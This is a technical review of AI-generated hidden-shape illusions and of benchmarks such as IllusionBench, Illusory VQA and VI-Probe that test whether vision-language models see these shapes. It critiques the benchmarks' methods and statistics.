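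The size of the squares limits how fine the controlled pattern can be. In a code of 25 × 25 squares that fills a 512-pixel picture, each square is about 20 pixels wide. The finest pattern of dark and light repeats every two squares, or 12.5 times across the picture. Window frames and roof tiles vary on a much finer scale.

QR Code Monster, the control network in several of the tests, works with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A tutorial from OpenVINO, a toolkit for running AI models, demonstrates the pairing. Hobbyists and small teams can make such networks because training one takes little computing power. Zhang and colleagues trained one for depth maps in five days on a single consumer graphics card, using 200,000 examples. When 12 people tried to tell its pictures from those of a model trained on a large computing cluster, they did about as well as if they had guessed.

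### Hybrid images

Vision researchers were combining a coarse picture with a fine one long before diffusion models. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, take the low spatial frequencies of one picture, I₁, and the high frequencies of another, I₂, and add them:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

The multiplication applies to the pictures' frequencies, not their pixels. G₁ and G₂ are filters that keep low frequencies, and each has a cut-off at which it halves a pattern's strength. In one example, the cut-offs are 16 cycles per image for the coarse picture and 24 for the fine one. A viewer sees the fine picture up close, but from a few metres away the eye can no longer resolve the detail, so the viewer sees the coarse picture instead.

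Viewing time also affects which picture people see. In earlier experiments that Oliva and colleagues describe, people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds identified the coarse picture, and people who saw it for 150 milliseconds identified the fine one first. The participants didn't notice that the hybrid contained two pictures.

A letter hidden by a QR-code network behaves similarly, because people identify letters by coarse structure. Oliva and colleagues cite a finding that noise masks a letter best at about 3 cycles per letter. If the E is 300 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture, that is about 5 cycles per image, far below the cut-off in their example. The letter therefore stays visible when a viewer squints or steps back far enough to lose the windows and roof tiles.

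Hybrid images and diffusion-generated illusions differ in how well their coarse and fine parts fit together. In a photograph, an edge that appears at one scale usually appears at neighbouring scales too. A hybrid image lacks this match because its coarse and fine parts come from unrelated pictures. Its makers have to align edges by hand, for example by placing an elephant's back along the horizon, so that the coarse edge seems to belong to the fine picture. When the edges align well, viewers take the rest of the coarse picture for shadow or noise. A diffusion model aligns edges throughout the picture because it draws the village to fit the E. It can put the edge of a roof where a stroke of the letter ends. The letter therefore extends beyond the low frequencies, especially at high conditioning strength, and no filter can separate it cleanly from the village.

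The hybrid-image work also explains why some shapes are hard to hide. Viewers group symmetrical and repetitive coarse patterns so readily that the patterns remain visible even up close.

### How the pictures spread in 2023

ControlNet appeared in February 2023, and its first popular use for hidden patterns was decorative QR codes. *Stable Diffusion QR Code 101* (Fu, 赛博迪克朗 and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the people behind QRBTF, a QR-code design service, who first showed it in a Reddit post. By July, the guide's contributors were collecting advice on blending a code into a painting while keeping it scannable.

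On 10 September, a Reddit user named Ugleh posted an image of a village whose buildings and shadows form a spiral, according to Know Your Meme's *Spiral Town / AI Spiral Art*. A village in a checkerboard pattern followed, and TechSpot's *Trippy AI-generated geometric villages attract plenty of praise* reports that one X post about it had almost 7 million views. Viewers immediately notice repetitive patterns like spirals and checkerboards.

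Words came next and were often harder to see. Artnet News described a scene in which the word "OBEY" appears only when the viewer squints or shrinks the picture, and noted worries about subliminal messages. Some viewers didn't realise the scenes were generated. One image from a set of spiral-shaped Iranian townscapes had over 110,000 likes on an Instagram account about archaeology. Snopes traced the set to a maker who had openly credited Stable Diffusion and ControlNet.

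### A letter in a village at three strengths

*ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used QR Code Monster to hide words at conditioning strengths of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could read 0.1%, 0.7% and 6.9% of the words, respectively. These settings can serve as low, medium and high for the E in the village. The brightness values below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented to illustrate the information in each picture.

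At low strength, the strokes of the E are on average 0.05 darker than the rest of the village. Up close, a person sees houses, some slightly in shade, but may find the letter by squinting. Suppose a VLM's vision encoder uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and the average brightness of a patch varies by about 0.15 because some patches show snow and others show doorways. A difference of 0.05 is then too small to detect in any single patch. But strokes 60 pixels wide in a letter 400 pixels high cover about 340 patches. Averaging over that many reduces the random variation to 0.15/√340, or about 0.008, and the difference is about six times as large. The real margin is smaller because neighbouring patches often show the same roof. The encoder still receives enough information to detect the letter, but it has to combine the right patches over a large area.

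At medium strength, the brightness difference might be 0.15, as large as the ordinary variation between patches. Roof edges and alleys begin to line up with the letter's strokes. A person can see either the village or the letter and switch between them. The image gives the model both the coarse brightness pattern and pieces of the outline that it could join up.

At high strength, with a difference of 0.4, a person sees the E first, and the village looks contrived because its houses are packed into three bars and a spine. Sharp edges run along most of the outline, so a model can read the letter much as it would read a sign. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can combine faint differences over a large area.

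### What can go wrong

The shape can disappear entirely if the conditioning strength is too low or the prompt guidance is too high. It can also disappear if the scene has too few dark or light areas to form it. A village has dark roofs and pale walls, but an empty snowfield has almost nothing dark to place where a letter's strokes should be. If no trace of the letter remains, a model that describes only a village is correct, but the test counts its answer as a failure.

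The opposite fault is that the generator draws the shape as an explicit object, such as a cat or a cat-shaped sculpture in the village square, instead of a village arranged like a cat. ControlNet's training encourages this. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the captions with empty text so that the network would learn to recognise what a control image shows. When they gave it an ambiguous shape and a prompt that named no content, it drew objects that fitted the shape. A prompt that describes a full scene makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A picture with an explicit object tests ordinary object recognition, so including it raises a model's shape recall without showing that the model can find hidden shapes.

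The picture can also keep the overall shape but lose the detail that identifies it. Only the lower bar distinguishes an E from an F. In the low-strength example, the bar covers only about 73 patches, so the random variation in their average is about 0.018. The bar stands out by less than three times that amount, compared with six times for the whole letter. If a pale road crosses the bar, the picture shows a readable F, and a model that answers "F" is marked wrong. Thin parts such as a cat's whiskers or tail are at similar risk.

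ControlNet follows a control image only approximately, even in its standard use. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from maps that label regions such as sky, road and building, then used another model to recover the maps from the pictures. The overlap with the correct regions averaged 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.58 when the same model worked on the original photographs. These scores don't apply to hidden letters, because that network was trained on region maps rather than QR codes. Still, makers of hidden-shape tests can't assume that a shape in the control image also appears in the finished picture.

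### Checks a test maker needs

The control image needs checking first, because a model that can't name the plain black silhouette won't name it when it is hidden in a village scene either. That failure wouldn't show whether the model can recognize hidden shapes. Hemmat and colleagues therefore generated their zero-shot test pictures only from silhouettes that models could classify.

*Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) introduces four datasets, and this check matters for some of them. One hides handwritten digits, another generated pictures of animals, a third short strings of characters, and the fourth items of clothing from a standard collection of small greyscale images. The clothing categories include shirt, T-shirt, pullover and coat, which have very similar outlines. A viewer could tell them apart by their buttons and collars, but these details are the first to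 disappear among the houses.

People then have to check the finished pictures, and the results should be reported separately for each strength. If viewers recognise 100% of the shapes at high strength, 98% at medium and 60% at low, the 86% average hides how many of the low-strength pictures are unreadable. Rostamkhani and colleagues asked three people per dataset to label a 10% sample. Each person first chose a label without help, then saw the correct one and said whether they could see the shape. The second answer can separate shapes that are present but easy to miss from shapes that aren't there. But it is weaker evidence, because people who have been told what to look for may see it even when it isn't there.

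Checking a sample gives an estimate of how many pictures are faulty but doesn't remove the faulty ones from the rest of the set. If people can't find the shape in 5% of the sample, about 5% of the unchecked pictures are probably faulty too, and a perfect viewer would score around 95%. The estimate also depends on viewing conditions, since people who can step back or shrink the picture will find more shapes than people who see it at a fixed size.

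The scenes need to vary, and every shape should appear in the same range of scenes. If most of the cats were in villages and most of the rabbits in forests, a model could learn or guess the hidden animal from the scenery. Liu and colleagues put each target into 20 scenes from a pool of 200, and Rostamkhani and colleagues had four language models write 1,027 scene descriptions. When descriptions are written freely, a scene may visibly contain one of the possible answers. If a deer stands in a forest whose trees form a horse, "deer" is the wrong answer even though the picture shows one. Generators can also add unwanted content. Rostamkhani and colleagues screened their descriptions for offensive material, but human reviewers still found some in the pictures, and the team then removed what automatic detectors flagged.

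Finally, a test needs some pictures with nothing hidden in them, since a model may name a shape just because the question implies that there is one. If a model reports an animal in 60% of the pictures that contain one and in 50% of those that don't, it is mostly guessing. Rostamkhani and colleagues included a "No illusion" class of the same size as the others. With ten animal classes, that class makes up about one picture in eleven, so a model that always names an animal loses only about 9 points of overall accuracy. The rate of false reports should therefore be given separately.

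The simplest way to make an empty picture is to keep the same prompt and starting noise and set s = 0. The result matches the scene description but lacks the unusual light and shadow that a control image causes, and a model could learn to treat that light and shadow as a sign that something is hidden. A stricter comparison uses a control image of meaningless blobs, with the same amount of black as the letter and at the same strength. People would have to check these pictures too, since blobs can look like something.

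## Whether vision-language models see the hidden shapes

In 2024, two teams tested VLMs on thousands of hidden-shape pictures, and the models did badly on both tests. A low score can have several causes. If a model answers "village" when shown a village in the shape of a cat, its vision may be too weak to find the cat, it may be repeating an answer it learned from similar pictures, or the question may have led it to describe the scene. Researchers have since built controls that help separate these explanations, though mostly with other kinds of pictures.

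### How IllusionBench works

Hemmat and colleagues built IllusionBench in three sets. They combined every control image with each of 11 scenes at several conditioning strengths, so the first set has 48 × 11 × 13 = 6,864 images.

| Set | Hidden shapes | Classes | Control images | Strengths | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllusionBench-IN | objects and animals | 16 | 48 | 13 | 6,864 |
| IllusionBench-LOGO | brand logos | 21 | 39 | 13 | 5,577 |
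| IllusionBench-ICON | emoji | 6 | 456 | 4 | 20,064 |

The scenes are clouds, a forest, an ocean, origami, sand dunes, a bazaar, a city, a medieval village, a museum, Times Square and an underwater view. The first set uses 12 of the 16 categories from the cue-conflict test and replaces the other four with similar ones that have clearer outlines. In the emoji set, a model has to name a broad category, so an owl and a turtle both count as "animal".

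The team asked about the shape and the scene in separate questions. Shape recall is the share of images for which the model identifies the hidden shape, and scene recall is the share for which it identifies the scene. A model can score 100% on both, whereas every texture answer lowers its shape-bias score.

For the shape question, models were told that elements of the background formed a shape and were asked for a single word. The answer options included all the scene and shape names, totaling 27 in the first set, 32 in the second and 17 in the third, so random guessing would score between 3% and 6%. A model that guessed only among the shape names would do better, especially on the emoji set, where it would get one in six right, or 17%.

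People recognised 95.6% of the shapes in a sample of the first set, 97.17% of the logos and 96.8% of the emoji. The paper gives the number of participants as 60 in its main text and 106 in its appendix. The sample from the first set covered all 13 strengths evenly, so few of its pictures can have been unreadable. Even if every error had been at the weakest strength, people would still have recognised about 43% of the shapes there.

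Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the models' scores. The participants had read an introduction to the task with several solved examples and passed a ten-image test, while the models had only the prompt. The human figures show that people who know what to look for can see the shapes.

Other benchmarks have names very similar to IllusionBench, the hidden-shape test by Hemmat and colleagues. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists IllusionBench+, a separate collection with 164 original illusions and 19 altered ones. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by another team that is also called IllusionBench and covers visual illusions in general. These last two may be editions of the same work.

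### What the models named

Hemmat and colleagues tested 14 VLMs from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and several versions of LLaVA. Most named between 10% and 30% of the hidden shapes in each set. For the emoji, the lower part of that range is no better than guessing among the six categories. On images from Stylized-ImageNet, all 14 models scored above 30%. GPT-4o had higher shape recall than the open models on all three sets, and Gemini Flash did on two. LLaVA did best among the open models.

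These recall figures are averages over all conditioning strengths. A score of 30% on the first set could mean that a model finds some shapes at every strength, or that it finds nearly all of them at the four strongest settings and none at the other nine.

Nearly all the models named the scene more often than the shape, and Hemmat and colleagues conclude that VLMs are still biased towards scenes and textures. The difference in recall alone doesn't establish a bias, because an unbiased model would also recognize the scene more often. Almost every part of a forest picture shows forest, while a viewer has to combine many parts to see the hidden shape. A further experiment with worked examples provides better evidence, since models often answered with the scene when asked for the shape.

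Some of the correct answers may also reflect ordinary object recognition. Before Hemmat and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on such images, it recognised very few shapes except in the museum scenes, some of which show the shape as a sculpture.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A VLM might fail because it doesn't understand what kind of answer the question calls for. Hemmat and colleagues therefore showed five models up to eight example pictures with their answers before the test picture, without training the models further. In the four conditions they tested, either no example shared the test picture's shape or scene, one shared its shape, one shared its scene, or one shared its shape and another its scene.

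Scores went up and down as the number of examples grew. For most models, an example with the same hidden shape left shape recall unchanged or lowered it. LLaVA got 97.9% correct after a single example of the same shape, probably because it copied that example's label, which was also the right answer. With four examples, it often wrote a description, such as "a paper sculpture", instead of choosing an option, and its score fell to almost zero.

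Examples sometimes helped models name the scenes. Qwen-VL-Chat named 51.4% of the scenes after four examples from other scenes, and 88.1% when one of the four showed the same scene. The examples may have helped by reducing the plausible answers from eleven to four.

The team also tried four versions of the prompt on the logo set, including one that told the models to ignore the background. Recall hardly changed, so the wording probably wasn't the main problem for these five models. All of them were fairly small and none was newer than 2024, so the experiment can't show how larger models would use examples.

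### Illusory VQA

In *Illusory VQA*, the other benchmark from 2024, Rostamkhani and colleagues told the models that there "might be an illusion of something in the image or not", then had them choose from ten possible shapes and "No illusion", so the models couldn't answer by naming the scene. Random guessing scores about 9%. The test sets contain 1,219 pictures for digits, 1,267 for clothing, 1,100 for animals and 3,300 for character strings.

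The team tested each model on the plain source images, the hidden-shape pictures, and filtered versions of those pictures. The filter imitates squinting by blurring the picture heavily, removing the colour and then sharpening it slightly. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the eight models, in the order plain / hidden / filtered.

| | Digits | Clothing | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9 / 37.5 / 68.0 | 67.1 / 16.7 / 48.7 | 100 / 34.9 / 84.0 |
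| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 89.4 / 21.8 / 63.8 | 67.3 / 11.1 / 40.6 | 87.2 / 25.3 / 85.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.5 / 9.0 / 9.0 | 38.6 / 9.0 / 13.7 | 100 / 13.9 / 51.2 |
| CLIP | 26.0 / 15.3 / 21.2 | 41.2 / 13.9 / 44.8 | 100 / 42.6 / 85.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 61.7 / 15.7 / 40.2 | 64.4 / 11.7 / 45.2 | 100 / 32.6 / 93.7 |
| People | – / 96.7 / – | – / 74.6 / – | – / 93.0 / – |

The results for animals are the easiest to interpret, because four of these models recognised every plain animal. When the animals were hidden, GPT-4o's margin above chance fell to about 29% of its value for plain animals. CLIP recognised only 26% of the plain digits, so its failure on hidden digits is weak evidence about the effect of hiding them. LLaVA's detailed scores for hidden digits match those of a model that gives the same answer to every picture. GPT-4o's scores for plain digits and plain clothing cover only 22% and 71%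 of the images, so its drops on those two sets are uncertain.

A prompt that invites models to name the scene can't fully explain their failures, because they also scored low on the animal pictures, where the scene wasn't among the options. GPT-4o missed about two thirds of those pictures. The models could, however, choose "No illusion" or name an animal that was visibly part of the scene.

Filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on animals from 34.9% to 84.0% and BLIP-2's from 32.6% to 93.7%. Most of the pictures therefore contained the animals, and the models could recognise them once the filter removed most of the scene. The gain doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the original failure.

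Rostamkhani and colleagues also say that BLIP-2 with the filter outperformed people on the animals. The difference is 0.7 points, which is less than one picture in the sample of about 110 that each person saw. The tasks also differed, because people had to find the animals in the unfiltered pictures.

For hidden strings of three to five characters, the team measured the error rate as the number of single-character edits needed to correct each answer, divided by the string's true length. GPT-4o's error rate was 7% on plain strings, 169% on hidden ones and 122% on hidden ones after filtering. People had an error rate of 13% on the hidden strings. A rate above 100% requires answers that are longer overall than the true strings, so the model must often have written characters that weren't there. HC-Bench, a later set that Chen and Soydaner describe, hides objects as well as longer text in Latin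 and Chinese script.

### Pictures that resemble illusions but aren't

A model can also answer correctly without seeing what the question is about. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Many web pages explain this, so a model that answers "they are equal" may have recognised the picture and recalled the explanation. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested this by making look-alikes of ten famous illusions with the illusion removed. In his version of the Müller-Lyer picture, one line really is much longer. His version of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit shows an ordinary duck.

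Eight VLMs were tested in December 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised real illusions as illusions, but they also reported most of the look-alikes, which only resemble illusions, as illusions. The other five models did poorly on all kinds of pictures. With only ten look-alikes, one picture changes a score by ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models.

Ullman suggests that these models match a picture to similar ones from training. Weak vision could also cause wrong answers, so he included simpler control pictures for nine of the ten questions. The three leading models got some of these wrong too, so he can't fully rule out weak vision. But they often described the controls as illusions, which looks more like a learned response than an inability to see the lines.

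The wording of the question also affected the results. When Ullman began it with "In the following visual illusion", the three leading models treated nearly all the look-alikes as illusions and did much worse on the controls. The pictures were the same, so difficulty seeing them doesn't explain the drop.

The IllusionBench prompt could have a similar effect because it states that there is a shape. The benchmark has no pictures without a hidden shape, so it can't check whether models report shapes that aren't there. In one of their tests, Liu and colleagues use the same prompt for pictures with and without a hidden object, and the prompt allows the answer "none".

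### Illusions with the answer reversed

Sun and colleagues extended this idea with VI-Probe, a program that generates variants of 27 classic illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. VI-Probe can keep the circles but make the discs differ in size, at ten levels of strength. For each picture, it also makes a control without the surrounding circles, so the model compares only the two discs.

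The team asked each model whether the two targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different. An answer pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The table shows some of the results for 15 models from 2025, in percent.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
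| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

The last column compares the two changes in accuracy:

R = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |original control − altered control|

For GPT-5, this ratio is 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97. Sun and colleagues take a ratio well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision, and one well below 1 as a sign of weak vision.

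GPT-5's result is good evidence that it memorised answers. A model that always answered "the same" would score 100% on the original illusions and 0% on the altered ones, and GPT-5 came close to that. When the surrounding circles or other distracting parts were removed, GPT-5 detected about half of the real differences and rarely reported one that wasn't there, so weak vision alone doesn't explain why it detected almost none when the familiar pattern was present. The pattern might also make the comparison harder, as it does for people, so some of the gap may have a visual cause.

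The ratio is less useful at the low end. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gets only 0.13 because its accuracy on the original illusions was already too low to fall much. Claude Haiku 4.5 gets a low value because its accuracy on illusions changed only slightly, and the absolute value hides that the change was an increase. Accuracy on the controls generally fell as the team made the differences stronger, even though larger differences should be easier to see. GPT-5's fell from about 70% to 25%.

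Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points for altered pictures and fell by 84 points for originals. They conclude that the instruction suppressed memory and revealed the model's visual ability, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 switched from mostly answering "the same" to mostly answering "different". Better vision should have improved accuracy on the altered pictures without lowering it on the originals. Two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, did improve by more than five points on both kinds of picture.

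VI-Probe uses classic illusions, so it can't show how often memory causes failures on hidden shapes. A newly generated picture of a village has no well-known answer for a model to recall. But the hidden-shape benchmarks are public, so a later model may have seen their pictures and labels in training.

### Pictures without local clues

A model that names a hidden cat may have found one ear and guessed the rest. To rule out such clues, *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) uses topological properties, which stay the same when a figure is stretched or bent. Examples are whether all the figure's parts are connected and how many holes it has. The test pictures are random maze-like patterns of three topological types. A small section looks much the same in all three, so a model has to combine information from the whole picture to tell them apart.

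Every picture comes with the same question and five options, two of which are never correct. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy, and always choosing the same one of the three options that can be correct gives 33.3%. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models on 300 pictures at the easiest level, a grid of 29 × 29 cells. Accuracy ranged from 12.0% for o3 to 33.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o scored 22.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 24.3%.

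Each model gave nearly the same mix of answers for all three types of picture, so its answers hardly depended on the picture. This is more informative than the low accuracy. The pictures had no scene to describe and no familiar illusion to recall, so neither can explain the result. The remaining explanations are weak vision and a failure to understand the question. Asking the same question about a few very simple figures would help separate these two. A human baseline, which the paper doesn't give, would show how hard the mazes are.

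Zhou and colleagues also report that stronger reasoning models did worse within each family, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with vision. Their own data point to a less interesting cause. If a model's answers don't depend on the picture, its accuracy is simply

accuracy = share of answers that are possible / 3

By this formula, o3's 12.0% means it chose one of the three possible answers only 36% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 33.3% means it always did. In fact, o3 strongly favored an option that is never correct. The ranking therefore reflects which letters the models tended to guess, and doesn't show that any of them saw more than another.

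The conclusion that VLMs have a profound inability to perceive global features is also too broad. Blurring a maze turns it almost evenly grey, while blurring a hidden animal leaves a silhouette. GPT-4o was at chance on the mazes but recognised 84% of the filtered animals, so it can use a large shape when little else is visible.

Weak vision can mean that a model's internal features lack a shape, or that they contain it but the model fails to report it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) examined this with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from those features, and found that the probes matched unfamiliar shapes more accurately than the models did in their answers. For InternVL3.5, the gap was larger for unfamiliar shapes than for ones with common names, such as a star. Probes have an advantage because they are trained on the task, but that applies to both kinds of shape. If the same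 is true of hidden shapes, a model's features could contain information about the cat even when it answers "village".

### Evidence from newer models

IllusionBench and Illusory VQA cover models from 2023 and 2024, and the two later tests cover models from 2024 and 2025. Models' vision has improved since then, so these scores don't show how well current models perform. Several studies from 2026 test newer models for the same weaknesses, but with pictures that contain no hidden shapes.

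Memory is still a plausible source of answers. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 three classic illusions and a little-known one. Both models named the classic illusions correctly in all 20 attempts at each, and never named the little-known one. A test that uses only famous pictures can't rule out that models recall the answers, although naming an illusion doesn't prove that they do.

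Some visual weaknesses also persisted into early 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking read grids of text characters much better than grids of plain squares. The gap was 53.8 points for Claude and 34.1 for Gemini, on a score that accounts for both missed cells and false reports. Gemini's gap was smaller partly because it did worse on the text grids.

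*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from a photograph and asked about that part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right for 44.1% of the edited pictures, GPT-5.2 for 57.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for 75.4%, although all three had recognised at least 93% of the parts before the edit. The errors suggest that models fill in parts that are usually there, which could also make them overlook an unexpected shape, such as a cat hidden in a village scene.

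Some models in the same study could work on the image while they reasoned, which, according to the study, helps most when a model has been trained to do it. Cropping and zooming help with small details, such as a missing part, but are less obviously useful for a hidden letter, because a close-up shows windows and roof tiles and only a piece of the letter. To see the letter, a model would need to shrink or blur the whole picture.

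## Augmentations and illusions compared on the same faces and words

Tests with hidden shapes rarely show how a model handles milder changes to the same pictures. The Perceptual Observatory, published by Anvekar and colleagues in December 2025, tested eight models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 families on faces and printed words altered with both pixel-level augmentations and stylised illusions. The augmentations made little difference, but the illusions brought most models close to chance accuracy. Several of the paper's conclusions about model size, reasoning and the vision encoder don't fit its own results.

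### How the team made the pictures

The faces come from 1,000 photographs of celebrities. MediaPipe, a software library that finds facial landmarks, supplied a box around each eye, the nose and the mouth. Two of the researchers drew their own boxes on 10% of the photographs, and their boxes overlapped with MediaPipe's by 98%.

The 1,000 words, each two to ten characters long, come from a pool of about 267,000 in 21 categories, such as food and cities. A program drew them in various fonts and letter cases at the top, centre or bottom of the picture, level or tilted by 45 degrees. It also recorded the exact box around each word.

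Every face and word has 15 augmented versions and 15 illusions. With the originals, this makes 31,000 pictures per set and 62,000 in all.

Anvekar and colleagues list the augmentation settings in their supplement, for pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels. The augmentations include Gaussian blur with an 11-pixel kernel, a 21-pixel median filter, 7-pixel motion blur, a zoom blur of 5% to 7%, Gaussian noise with σ between 0.05 and 0.1, and salt-and-pepper noise on at most one pixel in a thousand. They also include JPEG compression at quality 20 to 50, posterisation to 4 bits, a colour shift of up to 20 levels, and a gamma shift between 0.8 and 1.4. The other five are glass blur, two more kinds of noise, chromatic aberration (coloured fringes along edges), and sharpening.

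For the illusions, the team used Stable Diffusion with ControlNet. Each prompt combines a scene, a style and a kind of light, such as a rainy alleyway, Gothic and neon glow. A negative prompt steers the generator away from glitches and low quality. The conditioning strength was 3.0 for faces and 1.2 for words, and the prompt guidance was 7.5 for faces and 10.5 for words. Weaker conditioning and stronger guidance both tend to make a hidden shape harder to see, so the two sets likely differ in difficulty as well as content.

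### The three tasks

In the matching task, the model receives an original face or word, called the support image, followed by four candidates. One candidate is an altered version of the support image. Two are similar distractors, either the nearest faces in CLIP's feature space or words that differ by one character. The fourth comes from the other set, so a face question includes one picture of a word. For words, the prompt also spells out the word in the support image.

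The grid task reverses the order by showing the altered picture first. The model then has to find the original in a 2 × 2 grid with the same mix of wrong options. Each original appears once in each of the four cells.

In the third task, the model has to draw boxes around the facial features or the word in the altered picture. In the guided version, the prompt gives the coordinates of all the boxes in the original picture. In the semi-guided version, it gives only one facial feature's box, or the top left corner of the word's box. The score is intersection over union (IoU):

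IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

All the prompts ask for JSON, a structured text format, and for a written explanation of the answer.

### What happened in matching and in the grid

The table gives accuracy in percent, in the order original / augmented / illusion. "Reasoning" marks models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

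| | Face matching | Word matching | Face grid | Word grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.66 / 29.57 / 22.57 | 21.00 / 25.66 / 24.66 | 25.00 / 24.95 / 24.98 | 25.75 / 25.53 / 25.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.21 / 80.52 / 10.00 | 75.00 / 76.26 / 19.33 | 64.75 / 65.66 / 29.81 | 43.75 / 47.43 / 36.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.48 / 65.10 / 31.61 | 56.00 / 64.06 / 36.80 | 98.25 / 98.66 / 48.40 | 87.75 / 88.40 / 47.06 |
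| Gemma-3-4B | 24.75 / 30.09 / 25.67 | 23.00 / 27.66 / 29.20 | 45.00 / 47.10 / 28.85 | 46.25 / 45.56 / 29.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.44 / 67.98 / 32.34 | 66.00 / 65.46 / 30.53 | 84.75 / 84.44 / 40.03 | 64.50 / 64.93 / 40.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.21 / 84.35 / 43.16 | 96.00 / 93.20 / 32.13 | 71.50 / 68.63 / 31.40 | 69.00 / 67.50 / 38.46 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.81 / 23.56 / 26.86 | 13.00 / 19.11 / 26.20 | 81.75 / 79.71 / 36.56 | 47.00 / 44.53 / 27.31 |
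| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning | 3.96 / 13.53 / 15.97 | 8.00 / 12.99 / 13.40 | 29.25 / 31.73 / 26.66 | 6.25 / 6.33 / 9.56 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 27.72 / 40.66 / 26.66 | 34.00 / 37.86 / 26.73 | 98.50 / 97.91 / 47.08 | 71.25 / 72.40 / 43.55 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, reasoning | 27.72 / 35.77 / 27.19 | 27.00 / 33.13 / 28.46 | 89.25 / 92.53 / 51.18 | 44.00 / 44.59 / 49.41 |
| People | 100 / 100 / 89.11 | 100 / 100 / 83.86 | 100 / 100 / 87.55 | 100 / 100 / 79.98 |

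The results probably cover about 100 faces and 100 words, not 1,000 of each. The matching scores on original faces are all multiples of 1/101 (78.21% is 79 out of 101), and those on original words are whole percentages. The grid scores on originals move in steps of 0.25 points, which fits 100 pictures in four positions. With about 100 pictures, a score near 50% on the originals has a standard error of about 5 points.

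The drop on illusions is too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on the face grid fell from 98.25% to 48.40% with illusions, while augmentations changed every model's grid scores by less than 4 points.

A model can beat 25% without recognising the face. If it can tell only that the illusion contains a face and not a word, it can rule out the candidate from the other set and guess among the remaining three, which gives 33.3%. On illusions, only Gemma-3-27B clearly beat 33.3% in face matching, and no model did in word matching. Models did better on the grid, where the best scored between 47% and 51% on faces.

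### Scores below chance on unaltered pictures

When the matching task uses an original picture, the correct candidate is a copy of the support image, but several models still failed. InternVL3.5-8B chose the right word in 13.00% of cases, and its reasoning version chose the right face in 3.96%. With about 100 questions, bad luck is not a plausible explanation for either score.

These failures probably have little to do with vision. InternVL3.5-14B found the original face in the grid 98.50% of the time but matched only 27.72% of the same kind of faces when the candidates were separate pictures. One possible reason is that the prompts give the model five pictures and ask for a letter from A to D, but the published templates don't label the pictures with letters. A model that counted the support image as A would be off by one on every question. Answers that weren't valid JSON could also count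 as errors, and Anvekar and colleagues don't report how many there were.

Another oddity is that augmentations raised the matching scores in nine of the ten rows on faces and eight on words, by as much as 13.6 points. Blur and noise can't make a face easier to recognise, so the gain may come from the way the task is set up. The prompt describes one candidate as "generated from this image", which fits a slightly altered copy better than an exact one. If the team altered only the correct candidate, the alteration would also distinguish it from the others. The grid scores, for which the correct picture is always an unaltered original, show no such gain.

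Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 10.00% on hidden faces must also have a systematic cause. The model may have chosen a distractor that plainly showed a similar face over a scene in which the right face was hard to see. The task description doesn't specify whether the distractors were also illusions. If they weren't, part of the drop comes from which images were used as wrong answers.

### Words and the human baseline

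The matching results contradict the paper's claim that models score near the maximum on word tasks with ordinary pictures and stay accurate on illusions, while their accuracy on face tasks drops sharply. Gemma-3-27B fell from 96.00% to 32.13% on words and from 78.21% to 43.16% on faces. The four models that scored above 50% on both original faces and original words lost an average of 44 points on words and 37 on faces.

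The grid task provides some support for this. The four strongest models there (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the two larger Gemmas and InternVL3.5-14B without reasoning) kept 31% to 40% of their margin above chance on words, compared with 14% to 32% on faces. But they still lost most of that margin on words, and the different generation settings make the two sets hard to compare. Anvekar and colleagues describe the word results as generally stable on their project page, but that is true only for some models in guided localisation.

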